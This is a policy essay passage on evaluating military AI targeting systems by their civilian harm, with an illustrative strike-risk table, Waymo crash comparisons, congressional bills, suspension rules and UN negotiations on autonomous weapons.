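| Baseline | Last year's 100 raids and strikes, which killed 5 soldiers and 20 civilians |
| Operators | Expected deaths fall from 5 to 0 |
| Allied troops | No change expected |
| Rules of use | Crews watch for at least two hours and do not fire if they see a civilian; a colonel approves each strike |
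| Number of strikes | 150 (range 100 to 300) |
| Civilian deaths per strike | 0.12 (range 0.08 to 0.20) |
| Outsiders | 18 expected deaths (range 8 to 60) |
| Verdict | Acceptable up to 166 strikes a year at the expected death rate |
| Reopen if | There are more than 40 strikes in a quarter or more than 20 civilian deaths in a year, one attack kills ten or more civilians, or the rules of use change |

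The best estimate of 18 civilian deaths passes, because it is below last year's 20. But if both the number of strikes and the death rate reached the top of their ranges, 60 civilians would die, three times the baseline. If only the number of strikes did, 36 would die, and if only the death rate did, 30 would. In this example, uncertainty about how much the army will use the software matters slightly more than uncertainty about how well it works, but trials at a test site would reduce only the latter.

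A total above 20 deaths in a year should reopen the verdict on a system, not automatically reverse it. Even if the estimate of 18 were exactly right and each death were an independent event, the total would exceed 20 by chance in about one year out of four. In reality this would happen more often, because a single strike often kills several people. Automatic withdrawal at this threshold would therefore remove many acceptable systems, while a much higher threshold would leave bad systems in use for years. Using the threshold to start an investigation avoids both problems, though some investigations will find nothing wrong.

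The army also has to count deaths the same way before and after the change. If drones replace raids and soldiers no longer visit the houses, the recorded toll may fall simply because nobody finds the bodies. Outside counts, such as those by Airwars, are a useful check, especially if the same group was already recording deaths before the change.

### Driverless cars

Evaluators of driverless cars already report much of this. Waymo runs driverless taxis in several American cities and publishes comparisons between its cars and human drivers. In a 2025 paper in *Traffic Injury Prevention*, its researchers Kusano and colleagues compared 56.7 million miles of Waymo driving with an estimate of how often human drivers crash on comparable roads in the same cities. They found 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 82% fewer that injured cyclists. Fortune reported in November 2026 that Waymo's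 analysis had grown to more than 270 million miles, with 82% fewer injury crashes overall.

For robotaxis, the outsiders are pedestrians and cyclists, and separate figures for them matter for the same reason as in the studies of heavy vehicles. A heavily built robotaxi might protect its passengers very well but kill more pedestrians. A report that covers only passengers, or combines all injuries, could fail to show the added deaths.

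Waymo's figures are rates per mile, so, like harm per operation, they don't account for growth in use. If robotaxis are cheap, people may travel further, which would offset some of the gain. If harm per use falls by a fraction r, use can grow by a factor of 1 ÷ (1 − r) before total harm is back where it started. For pedestrians, with r at 0.92, driving could grow more than twelvefold, and for all injury crashes, more than fivefold. In the expanded case, harm per operation fell by only a quarter, so a third more operations cancelled the gain. A rate per use is therefore a reasonable measure if the improvement is very large and use cannot grow much, but a poor one for software that lets an army strike ten times as many targets.

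The baseline is also simpler for cars. A taxi passenger would probably have made the same journey with a human driver, whereas an army without AI might not have attacked at all. Outsiders on American streets also have ways to check Waymo's figures. Carmakers and taxi operators must report certain crashes to the federal safety regulator, the police keep their own records, and an injured cyclist can sue. People in Jamaame had no comparable way to make Africom explain the strike on their town. Like the Pentagon's reviewers, Waymo's researchers evaluate their own employer, but crash reports, police records and lawsuits make it harder for them to hide a bad result.

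### Prediction, secrecy and blame

Because nobody can be sure how an army will use a weapon, evaluators should state their assumptions about its use rather than give a single permanent verdict. A system that the Pentagon buys for a war with China may end up in Somalia under different rules. Still, armies already forecast use when they decide how many missiles to buy and how many crews to train, and they know a great deal about capacity. According to Just Security, American forces selected more than 1,000 targets on the first day of the Iran campaign, about ten times as many as they could have processed before Maven. An evaluator who knew of that increase could have asked what would happen to civilians if commanders used all of the added capacity.

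Where forecasts of a model's use fail, operators can count its actual use instead. In June 2026 the Pentagon's chief AI officer gave a sworn declaration in a lawsuit against Elon Musk's company xAI. He stated that the government version of xAI's chatbot, Grok, had contributed to work in Maven that sent more than 2,000 munitions to 2,000 targets within 96 hours. The Pentagon could evidently connect a model with a number of strikes when it had a reason to. It could use the same records to notice when use had passed the level an evaluation assumed.

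The declaration also weakens the objection that such data must remain secret. The Pentagon normally discloses very little. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports that a spokesperson said the Pentagon could not comment on the directive's review process for any particular weapon. Some of this secrecy is justified, because an enemy who knew that crews would never fire with a civilian in view might keep civilians beside its fighters. But the Pentagon could withhold the rules of use and still publish how many strikes it carried out and how many civilians were killed in each region every year. Inspectors with security clearance could compare those totals with the classified forecast and report whether the system had stayed within it. The public would have to trust the inspectors, which is less satisfactory than open data but better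 than the present arrangement.

Defenders of targeting software often argue that commanders cause the harm, and the evidence partly supports them. The same kind of drone flew over Somalia under both strict and loose rules. In Minab, a human analyst had recorded the change to a school in the wrong database. But an evaluation that lists the rules of use already accounts for this. It forecasts the harm from a tool used by particular people under particular orders, and when the orders change, the forecast no longer applies. The evaluation doesn't have to assign blame, just as regulators can measure the danger of heavy cars without accusing their drivers.

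The objection also overlooks that a tool can expand what a commander is able to do. A commander cannot bomb more targets than he can find, however little he cares about civilians, and in Gaza software greatly increased the number of targets commanders could find. The harm requires both the commander's decision and the machine's output, so a safety evaluation should include both.

### Proposals in Congress

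The American rules are under revision. On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered an update of Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and yearly reviews after that, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. Five days later, the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a version of the annual defence policy bill with its own rules for military AI. These rules would write the directive's review process into law and, as Liang notes, create a repository of system failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. In the same bill, the committee urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of these technologies.

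The Senate text goes further than the directive in some useful ways. It covers AI used in targeting as well as autonomous weapons. It would sort systems by how much human judgment they need to limit risks to the department's personnel and to civilians. It would also require systems to keep records of how they selected targets, which would make it possible to count the harm from each tool. But it would not require anyone to forecast civilian deaths or to report harm to personnel and civilians separately. The repository is for failures, so a strike that works as planned but kills civilians may never appear in it.

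Just Security compared the Senate's separate bills and found that none systematically required assessing the effect on civilians before deployment, or addressed the pace and scale of attacks. Senator Adam Schiff's bill comes closest on testing, since it would require tests in realistic conditions with civilians present. A bill by Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed would exempt some supervised systems that the defence secretary considers "safer and more reliable" than the alternatives. Unless the law specifies for whom a system must be safer, one that protected its crew at the expense of people on the ground might qualify. Slotkin's comparison with human error rates was a condition for waiving a ban. The committee's bill dropped the waiver, so it seems to have dropped the comparison too.

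The House version is less detailed but would extend the directive to AI meant to "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions about force, which would cover target-finding software like Maven. Negotiators from both chambers have to agree on one text, and Congress usually votes on it in December or January. In October, a bipartisan group of senators also proposed new reporting requirements and voluntary guidance for companies that supply the Pentagon with advanced models (Vincent, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*).

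New duties would achieve little without staff to carry them out. The Senate bill gives much of the testing to the Pentagon's office for operational testing, whose budget the department has proposed to cut by two thirds. The civilian-harm specialists who might check results in the field have also lost much of their funding. A bill by Senator Mark Kelly would protect part of their work by requiring the Pentagon to keep an office for it, though Just Security notes that this provision is not linked to the bill's rules on AI.

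### Pausing a system after grave harm

Hudson proposes a rule for AI systems already deployed. Credible evidence of grave civilian harm would suspend the system in comparable missions, start an independent review of the data and approvals, and require the Pentagon to explain publicly what part the system played. He borrows the idea from the "error budget" that software companies sometimes set for a service. If failures exceed an agreed level, the company stops releasing new features until engineers find and fix the cause. The Red Cross has similarly recommended retesting or suspending military AI when doubts arise about its reliability, safety or lawfulness.

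Such a rule would have applied to Minab within days. If the suspension had slowed attacks on missile launchers about to fire at a town, it would have put the town's residents in greater danger. Hudson's limit to comparable missions would reduce this danger, for example by suspending the software for fixed sites listed in old databases but not for moving launchers.

The proposal would do less about harm that accumulates slowly. In Somalia, harmful strikes killed only a few civilians each on average, and perhaps none would count as grave on its own. An error budget in the original sense would handle this better because it adds up small failures over time. The figure of 20 deaths a year in the illustrative entry works like such a budget. A military version would need one limit for each attack and another for the running total.

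Either limit depends on somebody recording the deaths. In *Autonomous military targeting*, Overton (2026) criticises Britain's defence ministry for failing to record civilian harm while it plans to introduce autonomous targeting. Without such records, the ministry cannot show that the new systems have made civilians safer, even if they have. It would also have no baseline, since nobody can reliably reconstruct years of earlier deaths after the change.

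### The United Nations talks

States spent three years in Geneva negotiating elements of possible rules on autonomous weapons, and their group of experts agreed on a report at the start of September 2026. The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that 128 countries backed it. In the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript of a later meeting, the chair said the text calls for human judgment and control, measures to reduce risk throughout a weapon's life, and users to be able to understand a weapon's expected effects in different circumstances.

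Austria complained at the same meeting that a few delegations had forced last-minute changes and the deletion of important paragraphs. Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) called the result "significantly watered down" but noted that a record number of states now supported negotiating binding rules. Russia said it saw no convincing case for new restrictions and argued that these weapons could reduce harm.

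On 21 November the states agreed to start developing international rules. The Science Diplomat reported that experts have two years to draft a text and that the conference did not decide whether the text will be legally binding. The requirement to understand a weapon's expected effects could become a basis for counting displaced risk, but the drafters would have to ask who bears those effects and consider them over a whole campaign as well as a single attack.

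The scope of the rules may matter even more. According to Al-Monitor (2026), the draft under discussion in March applied to systems that "identify, select and engage" targets without human intervention. That excludes software that identifies and proposes targets but leaves the attack to people. CSIS argues that software that combines sensor data and selects targets should itself count as a weapon system. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, favours updating the existing American definitions, although he too finds no agreement on what "autonomous weapons" means. If the negotiators keep the March wording, their rules will cover the drone that flew to a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, but not the software that helped to select targets in Iran.
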